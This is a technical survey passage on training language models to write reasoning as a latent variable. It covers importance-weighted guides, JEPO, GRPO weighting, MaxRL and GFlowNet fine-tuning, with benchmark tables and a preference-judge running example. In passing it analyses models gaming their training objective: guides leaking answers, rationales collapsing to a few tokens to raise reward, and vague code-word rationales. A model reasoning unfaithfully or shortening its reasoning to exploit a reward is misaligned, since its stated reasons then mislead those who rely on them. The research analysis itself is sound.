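Zhou and colleagues confirmed that length distorts the exact weights. In their data, the log-likelihood ratio between model and guide correlates strongly with the number of tokens in the rationale. They therefore estimate each weight, before rescaling, as

(p(z|x) / q(z|x,y))^(1/|z|) × (share of the model's answers that are correct, given z),

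where |z| is the number of tokens. The exponent turns the product of per-token ratios into their geometric mean. In the two-word example, a typical rationale now has a ratio of 0.98 whether it is 10 tokens long or 1,000, so short rationales lose their advantage.

This lowers the variance of the weights but introduces a bias, because the method no longer follows the true gradient of the bound. The bias can be large. For example, if two 1,000-token rationales have log-ratios of −20 and −50, their exact ratios differ by a factor of about 10^13, but their geometric means are 0.98 and 0.95. The method therefore hardly distinguishes a rationale the model might plausibly write from one it would essentially never write. The ranking then depends mostly on the other factor, the share of correct answers.

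To estimate that share, the reasoning model reads the guide's rationale and writes eight answers, which a program checks. This deals with the pasted endings that Phan and colleagues saw. The guide earns nothing by adding an answer after its rationale, because the model has to reach the answer from the rationale. The house example would probably score zero, since its reasoning leads to −10,000.

An alternative is to compute the probability that the model assigns to a reference answer. Zhou and colleagues show that checking sampled answers has lower worst-case variance when a correct answer can be written in many ways. If there are ten ways and the model has a 50% chance of producing one of them, the worst-case variance is 0.25 for a single checked answer and 2.25 for an estimate based on the likelihood of a randomly chosen correct one. When the correct answer has only one form, such as the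 letter A in a preference verdict, its likelihood is the exact probability of a correct answer, and sampling only adds noise.

### Forward and reverse divergence

A guide can also leak the answer in the rationale. Checking the model's answers makes this worse, because the model will repeat an answer that appears in the rationale. Zhou and colleagues observed such leaks in pilot experiments when they trained the guide on the same bound as the model, and they attribute the leaks to the direction of the KL divergence.

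Maximizing the ELBO over guides minimizes the reverse divergence, KL(q(z|x,y) ‖ p(z|x,y)). This divergence averages over the rationales the guide produces, so it penalizes the guide for producing rationales that are unlikely under the posterior but penalizes it little for leaving out likely ones. In the word-limit example, a guide that always produces the bullet-list remark has a reverse divergence of only log(1/0.75), or 0.29 nats.

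The forward divergence, KL(p(z|x,y) ‖ q(z|x,y)), averages over the posterior instead. It is infinite for that guide because the posterior gives word-counting some probability and the guide gives it none. Both divergences are zero when the guide equals the posterior, so the choice between them matters only for imperfect guides, which are the kind training produces.

To minimize the forward divergence, Zhou and colleagues' algorithm proceeds as follows:

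1. The reasoning model writes M rationales for a question, without seeing the answer.
2. For each rationale, the model writes several answers, and the share that are correct becomes its weight. The weights are rescaled to add up to 1.
3. The guide reads the question and the hint, and trains to reproduce the M rationales in proportion to their weights.

The guide thus trains only on rationales from a model that had not seen the answer and so could not leak it, never on its own text. But it learns only from questions the model sometimes solves, because if all M rationales fail, none of them shows what a successful one would look like. On the hardest questions, where a guide would be most useful, it has to generalize from easier ones.

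The evidence that reverse divergence causes leaks is thin, since Zhou and colleagues report their pilot experiments without figures. Their own comparison suggests that leaks are avoidable and that reverse divergence can produce a useful guide if the training is set up well. It includes Reinforcement Learning Teachers, a 2025 method that trains a guide by reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues show that its reward closely resembles the reverse-divergence objective. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this method averaged 47.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.9% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems and 47.9% to 49.0% for four variants of Variational Reasoning.

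### Results on Qwen3-4B

The main experiments use a much simpler version of the algorithm. Zhou and colleagues used a dataset of 16,710 mathematics and coding problems, each already paired with a long rationale from one of two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B-Preview, so the rationales were not really missing. The researchers fine-tuned a base model on this dataset, trained a guide on the same problems, and had the guide write eight rationales for each problem. Importance weighting here amounted to keeping the rationale with the highest weight. They added the chosen rationales to the original data and trained the final model on the mixture. They ran only one round of this process.

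The table gives average accuracy in percent for Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The mathematics column covers five benchmarks. The other column covers coding problems at three levels of difficulty, graduate-level science questions and a broad multiple-choice test.

| Training | Mathematics | Other |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.38 | 18.26 |
| General-Reasoner (GRPO on different data) | 41.54 | 36.90 |
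| Original rationales only | 51.35 | 40.40 |
| Original rationales plus the model's own, written without the hint | 48.18 | 37.80 |
| Original rationales plus the guide's, written with the hint | 55.72 | 46.12 |

Removing the answer hint lowered the mathematics average from 55.72% to 48.18%, about three points below the average from training on the original rationales alone. Adding rationales the model wrote without the hint therefore made results worse, so more training data of this kind can't explain the gain from the guide. The hint made the difference, but it contained more than a label. In the example Zhou and colleagues print, the hint is a full worked solution that goes through the definitions and rules out the wrong options before giving the letter.

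The gains varied a lot by task. Compared with training on the original rationales alone, accuracy rose from 19.5% to 33.7% on medium-difficulty coding problems, but only from 45.0% to 45.3% on the science questions. The mathematics gain was similar for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, at 4.2 points, but was only 1.7 points for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

Smaller experiments, with 1,000 problems and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, followed the algorithm more closely. Training on all eight rationales with their weights gave a mathematics average of 45.4%, compared with 43.7% for the best one alone and 40.4% for the original rationales. A guide trained on the other 15,710 problems did just as well, at 45.7%, so the guide was not simply recalling rationales for problems it had trained on. Replacing the share of correct answers with the raw likelihood of the reference answer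 lowered the score by 2.4 points.

These models did not drift towards empty rationales, so the changes seem to have fixed the problem with length. After training on the full dataset, one of the 7-billion-parameter models wrote an average of 5,677 tokens per problem on a standard mathematics benchmark, compared with 5,801 for the model trained on the original rationales alone. On a harder competition set, the first model wrote slightly more than the second.

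Zhou and colleagues evaluated only whether answers were correct, so their results are much weaker evidence about the quality of the reasoning. In one prompt, they instruct the guide to "methodically reverse-engineer the logical steps" from the question to a known answer. In the printed example, the question is which shape is equivalent to an equiangular parallelogram, and the guide gets a hint explaining that it is a rectangle. The guide begins "Okay, let me try to figure out this problem", works through all five options and repeatedly writes that it may have made a mistake. The reasoning is mostly sound, but the doubts are part of the style, since the prompt contained the answer. A model trained on such text learns to express doubt where the guide had no reason for it.

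### BoLT: latent thoughts behind web text

*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band et al., 2025) applies the same idea to pretraining, when a language model learns to predict ordinary text. It treats a web document as the compressed result of a longer process of thought. The latent variable is a "thought" that supplies the missing background and reasoning, and each passage of the document serves as the label. If a passage says that data should be centred before a certain statistical analysis, the thought might explain how uncentred data would distort the variances.

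One language model serves as both the model and the guide. During training, the thought goes before or after the passage, depending on a coin flip. The model learns to write a thought and then the passage when the thought comes first, and the guide learns to infer a thought from the passage when the passage comes first. Special markers indicate to the network which task it is doing.

BoLT (Bootstrapping Latent Thoughts) improves the thoughts using a form of EM. In the E-step, the guide proposes several thoughts for each passage, and the algorithm resamples them according to their importance weights. More proposals bring the result closer to the true posterior. The M-step trains the network on the chosen thoughts, which produces a better guide for the next round. Ruan and colleagues found that a model with about a billion parameters improved over at least three rounds and benefited from at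 least four proposals per passage.

In a different experiment, they had the stronger model GPT-4o-mini write the thoughts. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems was then 25.4%, compared with 5.7% after training on the raw documents and 19.4% with synthetic step-by-step paraphrases. This suggests that good thoughts are valuable, but it isn't evidence that a small model can find thoughts of that quality by itself.

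A passage of text is much harder to predict than a preference, so it distinguishes better between thoughts. Two thoughts that both lead to "A is better" may be impossible to tell apart by that label, but they are unlikely to predict every word of a paragraph equally well. Exact weights also don't reward copying. If a thought merely repeats the passage to come, the model was about as unlikely to write the thought as the passage, which cancels the benefit of predicting the passage well.

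### Coupled sampling from the model and the guide

*Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness of guides. Practice at writing rationales with the answer in view may not carry over after training, when the model has to work without the answer. The paper's method, CoVRL, uses one model with two prompts. One prompt asks for reasoning and then an answer, while the other supplies the answer and asks for the reasoning. For each training example, the algorithm chooses one of the prompts at random, with equal probability.

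The algorithm then treats every rationale as an imperfect sample from a mixture of the two distributions, defined token by token:

m(z_t) = ½ p(z_t | x, earlier tokens) + ½ q(z_t | x, y, earlier tokens).

The importance ratio of a token is m divided by the token's probability under the prompt that produced it. Since m includes half of that probability, the ratio is at least ½. In the two-word example, the guide's most likely word has a ratio of 0.92 instead of 0.83. CoVRL also applies each ratio only to the update for its own token, so the ratios aren't multiplied into a near-zero weight for the whole rationale. A KL penalty keeps the mixture close to the model's distribution without the answer.

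CoVRL rewards a rationale with the log-probability that the model assigns to the reference answer given the rationale, so it needs no program to check answers. Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions from outside mathematics, and its average over nine benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 50.2%. Under the same conditions, RLPR, which never shows the model the answer while it reasons, reached 47.9%, and RAVR, which always does, reached 47.8%. In this comparison, the guide apparently did not help by itself, and CoVRL's advantage over both came from combining rationales written with and without the answer. On graduate-level science questions, however, three of the five competing methods scored higher than CoVRL.

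Varying the mixture led to the same conclusion. Drawing 90% of rationales without the answer gave worse results than drawing 10% that way, and an even split beat both. At 90%, the rationales also became shorter during training. Wen and colleagues suggest that the reward was hard to raise, so the model reduced its KL penalty instead by writing less. Shortening rationales was also an easy way to improve the objective in reweighted wake-sleep, though that objective is different.

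Wen and colleagues say that their method keeps rationales coherent with answers. What they call incoherence includes cases where correct reasoning can earn a low reward because the model words its answer differently from the reference, as can happen with chemical equations. A guide that has seen the reference can steer towards the reference's wording, which makes the reward more reliable. But their main experiments track accuracy, reward, length and training losses, none of which shows whether the reasoning supports the answer.

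### What importance weights select for

Exact importance weights steer training towards the model's posterior, so they can even remove an improvement that the guide has made. The guide in the word-limit example counts words half the time, although the posterior gives word-counting a probability of only 0.226. The more samples the weights compare, the less of the training signal goes to word-counting:

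| Samples per question (K) | Share of training weight on word-counting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 8 | 26% |
| No limit | 23% |

The weights correct the training signal in this way no matter how the guide has shifted it, so they would also have helped if the guide had written too many remarks about bullet lists.

Preference labels also weaken the protection against leaks. Suppose a rationale only states the correct verdict. A guide that sees the label can write it with near certainty, while the model would write it about as often as it could guess the verdict without reasoning. The rationale's exact weight is therefore roughly the chance of a correct guess. If a problem has a thousand equally likely answers, that weight is 0.001, and almost any real attempt at reasoning would get a higher one. With only two responses to choose between, the weight is about 0.5, and many rationales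 with real reasoning would get a lower one once their per-token ratios were multiplied together.

The geometric mean removes the penalty for length, but also most of the penalty for leaking the answer. If stating the answer lowers the log-ratio by 42.5 nats, as in Phan and colleagues' run, the exact ratio falls by a factor of about 3 × 10^18. The same drop, spread over a 1,000-token rationale, lowers the geometric mean by only 4%. A rationale that leaks the answer and so gets all eight answers right would then outrank one that doesn't leak it and gets six right. Variational Reasoning relies on its forward-trained guide to keep leaking rationales out of the sample.

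Forward training doesn't favor good reasons either. It trains the guide to imitate the model's own successful rationales, and in the word-limit example three quarters of those are remarks about the bullet list. The mixture in CoVRL and the checking of sampled answers address instability and shortcuts. They keep training from collapsing into text that contains no reasoning. Preventing that collapse is necessary for sound rationales, but neither method selects for them.

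Any pressure towards soundness in these experiments probably came from information beyond the label. Zhou and colleagues had rationales from stronger models and worked solutions to use as hints, and Ruan and colleagues had passages of text to explain. A reward model that writes its critiques around a known preference has much less to work from, because its hint may be a single letter.

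## JEPO and GRPO: reinforcement learning without a guide

A guide brings its own problems. It has to see the answer without leaking it, and its importance weights become erratic over long rationales. The simplest alternative is to let the model's own prior do the guide's job. Putting q(z|x,y) = p(z|x) into the ELBO makes the KL term zero, which leaves

log p(y|x) ≥ Σ_z p(z|x) log p(y|x,z).

The model writes a rationale without seeing the label, and the rationale's score is the log-probability the model then gives the label. The likelihood ratio between model and guide is always 1, so the rationale's length no longer distorts the weights.

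The bound is looser without a guide. The gap between its two sides is KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z|x,y)), the divergence of the prior from the posterior, which is 0.07 nats in the word-limit example and much larger on questions where most rationales fail. The gap is zero when the label has the same probability under every rationale the model might write. This can happen because the rationales all support the label equally well, or because the model's prediction doesn't depend on the rationale.

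### JEPO's gradient

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, built a training algorithm on this bound and called it JEPO, after Jensen's inequality, which proves the bound. The model's parameters affect both p(z|x) and p(y|x,z), so the product rule gives a gradient with two terms:

∇L = E_p[log p(y|x,z) ∇ log p(z|x) + ∇ log p(y|x,z)].

The first term is a policy gradient whose reward is the log-probability of the label. The second is ordinary supervised learning, which trains the model to state the label after the rationale it has just written. Neither term needs a program that checks answers, so the label can be a page-long proof.

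A log-probability is never positive, so the raw reward would lower the probability of almost every sampled rationale and merely lower the good ones less. JEPO therefore samples n rationales per question and compares each reward with the average of the others. The difference is the rationale's advantage:

A_i = log p(y|x,z_i) − (1/(n−1)) Σ_{j≠i} log p(y|x,z_j).

The other samples don't depend on z_i, so the subtraction reduces noise without changing the expected update.

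The multi-sample version uses the tighter bound of Burda and colleagues. With the prior as the guide, each importance weight is just p(y|x,z), so the reward is the logarithm of the average of these probabilities over the n rationales. All n rationales share this reward, and the advantage of each is the amount by which it would fall without that rationale:

A_i = log(average over all n) − log(average over the other n−1).

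Suppose four rationales give the label probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.20. Their multi-sample advantages are +0.10, +0.08, +0.08 and −0.22. On the same scale, the one-sample formula gives +0.14, +0.12, +0.12 and −0.38. It penalizes the fourth rationale more because the logarithm of 0.20 is very low, whereas one poor rationale can lower an average of probabilities only so far. In the supervised term, the one-sample version gives each rationale a quarter of the weight, while the multi-sample version weights each rationale in proportion to the probability it gives the label, so the fourth gets only 7%.

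The working algorithm departs from the bound. It divides the advantages by their standard deviation, clips them between −1 and 1, penalizes badly formatted answers, and multiplies the supervised term by an adjustable weight.

### LaTRO, an earlier relative

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Are Hidden Reasoners*, had already trained models on nearly the same objective. Their method, LaTRO, adds a penalty for drifting away from the starting model p₀:

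E_p[log p(y|x,z)] − β KL(p(z|x) ‖ p₀(z|x)).

It samples 16 rationales per question, compares each with the others in the same way, and penalizes any that exceed a length limit, usually 500 tokens. Chen and colleagues call this "self-rewarding" because the reward comes from the model's own probabilities.

The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school math problems, when the model always picks the most probable next token. The fine-tuned models in the middle column were trained on the dataset's reference solutions, which LaTRO did not use.

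| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on reference solutions | LaTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 72.9 | 75.8 | 87.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8 | 57.2 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8 | 73.2 | 80.1 |

On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the average gain over the untrained models was only about one point. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models could already answer these questions well before training. For each trained model, the researchers picked the checkpoint with the best test accuracy, which somewhat inflates all the trained models' scores.

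The reward measures only how much the rationale helps this particular model predict the answer, though Chen and colleagues describe it as a measure of the rationale's quality. In arithmetic the two often coincide, since a miscalculation usually makes the right answer less likely. *GeneralThinker* (2026) still uses the same reward. It replaces the model's final answer with the correct one and scores the preceding reasoning by the correct answer's log-likelihood.

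### JEPO on short answers and on proofs

Tang and colleagues first tested JEPO on MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and four rationales per question. They compared it with reinforcement learning that used an algebra program to check answers. This baseline had an advantage because the same program also graded the test.

With the 8-billion-parameter model, ordinary reinforcement learning got higher reward on the training problems, but multi-sample JEPO did about as well on the test problems. With the larger model, JEPO reached about 70% on the test set, slightly above the baseline, though it also moved further from the starting model. With the same number of rationales, the multi-sample bound did better than the one-sample bound.

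The second dataset had about 22,000 mathematics problems, and the program could not check the answers to at least 40% of them. Some answers, for example, were logical expressions that can be written in many equivalent ways. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved slightly faster than JEPO by the program's grading. When a language model also judged the answers the program had rejected, JEPO did slightly better, especially on the uncheckable problems. A hybrid that used JEPO only when none of the four answers to a problem passed the check did well by both measures.

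The last dataset held 58,088 proofs. Tang and colleagues measured only the probability the trained models assigned to the reference proofs in the test set, and did not grade any generated proofs. By that measure, JEPO beat supervised fine-tuning on the proofs at both model sizes. Most of the progress depended on the supervised term. Cutting that term's weight to 0.01 made the model learn much more slowly, and removing it made the model level off at a worse result.

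On MATH, by contrast, small weights worked best, between 0 and 0.01. Tang and colleagues suggest that a heavy supervised term teaches the model to memorize the answer regardless of the rationale. This is the second way of closing the gap in the bound, and it would make a judge's rationale unfaithful. A preference verdict is even shorter than the answer to a MATH problem, so the risk is probably at least as great for judges.

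### An independent test

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on smaller models. The table gives the results on MATH for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, with four rationales per question. Perplexity is 1 when the model gives the reference answer a probability of 1, and it rises as that probability falls.

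| Training | Accuracy, most probable tokens (%) | Accuracy, random sampling (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, checked answers | 42.1 | 40.3 | 19.7 |
| Log-probability reward (one-sample bound) | 40.6 | 31.8 | 2.3 |
| JEPO (multi-sample bound) | 43.2 | 35.9 | 3.4 |
| Direct answers, no rationale | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.6 |

The three reinforcement-learning methods have similar results in the first column, but the other two columns show that they produce different models. Ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates probability on one answer, and its reward barely changes if the right answer has a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01. A log-probability reward penalizes that difference heavily, so the model spreads some probability over every plausible answer. As a result, a randomly sampled answer is wrong more often.

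On proofs, the rationales nearly vanished. The Llama model's rationales averaged 474 tokens before training, 9 after training on the one-sample bound and 34 after JEPO, including formatting tokens. Perplexity was 3.04 after both kinds of training, the same as for supervised fine-tuning with no rationale. The collapse resembles the empty rationales that Phan and colleagues saw with reweighted wake-sleep, but importance weights can't be the cause here. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, longer rationales tended to go with a lower probability of the reference answer, so writing less was the quickest way to raise the reward. On MATH the rationales also shrank at first, then grew back.

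Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by penalizing short rationales and by keeping the model close to its starting point. Both methods kept the rationales longer but made the reference proofs less probable. Getting the model used to rationales before training kept them at 100 to 200 tokens, but the results still only matched supervised fine-tuning. JEPO's gains on proofs may depend on scale, since Tang and colleagues trained about ten times longer and with larger batches. For a judge, these results mean that the reward keeps rationales from collapsing only where writing one makes the label easier to predict.

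### Success rates as weights

Reinforcement learning with checked answers has no log-probability in its reward, but it is closely related to the same likelihood. Write p for p(y|x), the rate at which the model gets a question right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is p, and the chain rule gives

∇p = p ∇ log p.

Plain reinforcement learning therefore follows the maximum-likelihood gradient for each question, multiplied by the success rate. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1−p)) when the group of samples is large. Its weight is then

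p / √(p(1−p)) = √(p/(1−p)).

| Objective | Weight at p = 0.1 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| GRPO | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Zhou and colleagues derived these weights, which set how strongly each update moves the model's rationales towards the posterior for a question. They pointed out that the weights favour easy questions. Under both plain reinforcement learning and GRPO, a question with a success rate of 0.1 gets one ninth of the weight of a question with a success rate of 0.9.

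GRPO does help with the hardest questions, where its weight shrinks only with the square root of the success rate p. At a success rate of 1%, its weight is 0.1, compared with 0.01 for plain reinforcement learning. But it gives even more weight to questions the model almost always answers correctly, about 10 at a success rate of 99%.

The older methods fit the same scheme. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning that keeps every success from a fixed number of tries gives each question weight p, because easy questions contribute more successes. STaR would do the same if it drew one random rationale per question and gave no hints. But it decodes greedily, so each question is either included or left out, and its hints add back some of the questions that failed.

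Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, describe the same differences as a choice of what to maximize. Plain reinforcement learning maximizes p, GRPO maximizes something close to arcsin(√p), and rejection sampling maximizes something close to log p. The weight in rejection sampling depends on how the algorithm counts successes, so the last result doesn't contradict the weight of p. The objective comes close to log p if the algorithm averages over the successes for each question, so that every solved question counts equally.

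The hard comparisons for a judge include those that could correct a bias. Suppose a judge nearly always picks the response with the tidier bullet list. It will have a low success rate on comparisons where the tidier response should lose because it breaks the word limit, and reinforcement learning gives these comparisons little weight. But a low success rate can also mean that the label is wrong, in which case the low weight helps.

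### Between reinforcement learning and maximum likelihood

Two methods from 2026 let the developer choose a point between the two objectives. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, start from the series

log p = −[(1−p) + (1−p)²/2 + (1−p)³/3 + …].

The factor (1−p)^k is the probability that k independent tries all fail. Keeping only the first term gives plain reinforcement learning, and keeping all of them gives maximum likelihood. If their method, MaxRL, keeps T terms, its weight on ∇ log p is

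1 − (1−p)^T,

which is the chance that at least one of T tries succeeds. With 16 terms, a question with a success rate of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.81 instead of 0.1.

MaxRL makes a small change to plain reinforcement learning. It divides the sum of the successful samples' gradients by the number of successes instead of the total number of samples. If two samples out of 16 succeed, each counts for a half instead of a sixteenth. If none succeeds, the question still contributes nothing.

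Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks. When a perfect checker could pick out correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to match GRPO. In a test on a million computer-generated mazes, MaxRL with 16 samples per maze outperformed GRPO with 128.

Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, use a single parameter q between 0 and 1. Their loss for each question is

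(1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q),

which equals 1 − p when q is 0 and approaches −log p as q approaches 1. The weight on ∇ log p is p^(1−q), so with q at 0.75 a question with a success rate of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.56.

They show that a model starting at a small success rate p₀ needs time proportional to at least 1/p₀ to escape that low rate under plain reinforcement learning, but only log(1/p₀) under maximum likelihood. In a simplified version of their model, going from one success in a thousand to one in two takes about 160 times longer with plain reinforcement learning. In some of their experiments, the starting rate was below one in a hundred million, and GRPO made no progress. Their method could still learn because it computes the probability of the label after each rationale, so it doesn't need to sample a correct answer first.

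The faster objective also makes the model learn wrong labels faster. When Lin and Ie corrupted 20% of the labels in FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, accuracy fell by six to seven points with q at 1 but by less than one point with q at 0.75.

People disagree on many of the labels in preference data, and here q also changes the verdicts the judge learns. When people prefer A in 84% of comparisons, maximum likelihood trains the judge to give A a probability of 0.84, while plain reinforcement learning trains it to pick A every time. Lin and Ie prove a formula that puts the optimal probability at 0.90 when q is 0.75 and 0.96 when q is 0.5. GRPO has the same optimum as plain reinforcement learning in this case, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the effects of the majority and minority labels equally.

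### Advantages in the word-limit example

None of these weights changes which rationale the objective rewards most within a single question. The table shows each rationale's average advantage in the word-limit example, relative to all the rationales the judge might write.

| Objective | Counts the words | Bullet-list remark | Praises B's detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sample bound | +0.194 | +0.140 | −1.364 |
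| Plain reinforcement learning | +0.110 | +0.060 | −0.640 |
| GRPO, large group | +0.300 | +0.164 | −1.746 |
| Maximum likelihood | +0.131 | +0.071 | −0.762 |

The entries in the first row are the logarithms of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, minus their average of −0.245. The other three rows are multiples of one another, because the objectives differ only in the weight they give the whole question. In every row, training mainly removes the rationale that praises B. The sound reason and the superficial one both gain, and under the one-sample bound their advantages differ by only 0.054.

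The judge also writes the bullet-list remark three and a half times as often as it counts words, so more of the reward goes to the remark. If each rationale had its own adjustable score, the first small step on the one-sample bound would raise the remark's probability and slightly lower that of word-counting, even though word-counting has the highest advantage. This reverses only later, when the judge has nearly stopped praising B and the advantages are about +0.042 for word-counting and −0.012 for the remark.

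JEPO's rescaling can magnify that small difference. If it computes the standard deviation within each group of four, then in a group with one word count and three bullet-list remarks, the word count gets an advantage of +1 after clipping and each bullet-list remark gets −0.58. Here the rescaling helps word-counting because word-counting predicts the label slightly better, but it would magnify a difference due to a lucky choice of words just as much.

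The supervised term trains the verdict rather than the rationale. It trains the judge to answer "A is better" after whatever rationale it has written, and it pushes hardest where that answer is least likely. Only a tenth of the rationales praise B, but they account for half of the total push on the verdict under the one-sample bound, compared with 18% under exact maximum likelihood. Each of these updates trains the judge to choose A after praising B.

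## GFlowNet fine-tuning: sampling rationales in proportion to their probability

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring rationales more common, and without a further constraint a judge may write much the same rationale every time. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues tried to train a sampler that writes each rationale in proportion to its posterior probability. They argue that keeping the full range of rationales helps the sampler generalize and makes it less likely to exploit flaws in its reward.

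### How a GFlowNet learns the posterior

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object step by step and learns to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its reward. Researchers introduced GFlowNets in 2021 to propose varied candidates in scientific discovery. In this case the object is a rationale, each step adds a token, and the reward is the joint probability that the original model gives to the rationale and the correct answer:

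R(z) = p(z|x) p(y|x,z).

Sampling in proportion to this product is the same as sampling from the posterior.

The original model stays frozen and supplies the reward, while a copy of it becomes the sampler. The training objective considers every point at which a rationale could have stopped. Write R(i) for the reward of the first i tokens taken as a complete rationale, and Q(i) for the probability that the sampler writes exactly those tokens and then stops. The loss for a rationale of n tokens is

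Σ_{0≤i<j≤n} [log(Q(j)/Q(i)) − log(R(j)/R(i))]².

If the first 20 tokens of a rationale have three times the reward of the first 10, the loss is lowest when the sampler produces the 20-token version three times as often as the 10-token one. Only ratios of rewards appear in the loss, so the intractable sum in the posterior's denominator cancels.

A sufficiently flexible sampler can bring the loss to zero for every rationale at once, so the training rationales can come from any source, without importance weights. Hu and colleagues used a mix of the sampler's current output, more random output, and high-reward rationales saved from earlier in training in a replay buffer. Unlike a guide, the sampler in their reasoning experiments takes only the question as input, so it also works on new questions without supplied answers.

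### Reward maximization, with and without a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, as LaTRO does. For a reward r(z) and a penalty of strength β, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the optimal distribution:

q*(z) ∝ p(z|x) exp(r(z)/β).

If the reward is the log-probability of the label, this becomes p(z|x) p(y|x,z)^(1/β). The table shows the targets of different objectives in the word-limit example, with the label probabilities held fixed.

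| Objective | Counts the words | Bullet-list remark | Praises B's detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the joint probability, no penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Maximize the label's probability, no penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Label's log-probability, β = 0.1 | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Label's log-probability, β = 1 | 23% | 75% | 2% |
| GFlowNet | 23% | 75% | 2% |

With β at 1, KL-penalized reinforcement learning and the GFlowNet have the same target. With β at 0.1, the reinforcement learning target is the distribution that exact EM reaches after ten rounds. Collapsing onto one rationale is not always bad for soundness. Under the second objective, the judge ends up always counting the words, because that rationale predicts the label slightly better.

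When the reward is only 1 or 0, every distribution that always succeeds maximizes the expected reward, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Adding a KL penalty leaves a single optimum. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) explain in *Wrong the Same Way* that equally rewarded responses then keep the relative odds they had in the original model, including any wrong responses that the checker accepts. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) show in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that as the penalty weakens, the target approaches the original model with its incorrect responses filtered out, which is again the posterior.

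In practice, reinforcement learning still tends to lose diversity. Kruszewski and colleagues blame the reverse KL divergence, which barely penalizes a model for leaving out likely rationales. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this loss to the expected-reward objective itself and treats the KL penalty as a way to counteract it that needs careful tuning.

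Li and colleagues also derive how plain gradient training moves two equally rewarded responses to one question, if each question has its own parameters. Their log-odds change at a rate proportional to

(π₁ − π₂)(1 − success rate),

where π₁ and π₂ are their current probabilities. The more common response keeps gaining on the other until the success rate reaches 1. In the word-limit example, the bullet-list remark would pull further ahead of word-counting even when both earn the same reward.

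Real models share parameters across questions, so what they learn on one question can change their answers to others. Li and colleagues trained a small network on single-digit multiplication with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer per question. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one question, the share of rewarded responses that were wrong fell from about 13% to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 questions, the share ended at 16% on average, and at a higher learning rate it rose by 60 percentage points. Praise for tidy formatting is probably closer to the second case, since such praise can earn a reward on many different comparisons.

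### Movie reviews and arithmetic

The 2023 experiments by Hu and colleagues used GPT-J, the same model as STaR. In the first, the model classified sentences from movie reviews as objective or subjective. It completed the phrase "This review is …" with a rationale of at most five tokens and then gave its answer. The sampler wrote ten rationales for each test sentence, and the majority answer was taken as the prediction. The table gives percent accuracy for three training set sizes.

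| Method | 10 labels | 20 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 61.3 | 61.8 | 65.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 |
| GFlowNet, empty replay buffer at the start | 64.7 | 68.7 | 77.0 |
| GFlowNet | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| GFlowNet, then supervised fine-tuning | 75.2 | 78.7 | 89.9 |

The last row amounts to one round of EM, with the GFlowNet supplying the samples. The GFlowNet's advantage with few labels depended on filling the replay buffer with candidate rationales before training. Without them, the GFlowNet did no better than supervised fine-tuning. The vote over ten rationales mattered less, since removing it from the version with the empty buffer lowered the score by one to three points.

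The rationales were often vague. The most common one for subjective sentences, making up 26%, was that the review is "about a movie review". The same phrase made up 7% of the rationales for objective sentences. It describes every item in the dataset, so it gives no reason for either answer, but it can still work as a code word for "subjective". Several other common rationales, such as "about a factual event" and "describing a factual event", differ only in wording.

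In the second experiment, the model added and subtracted whole numbers with a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time. It trained on problems with three or four numbers, using 1,000 questions with answers and 50 with worked solutions.

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
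| PPO, a policy-gradient method | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet, no worked solutions in the buffer | 22.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| GFlowNet, 50 worked solutions in the buffer | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

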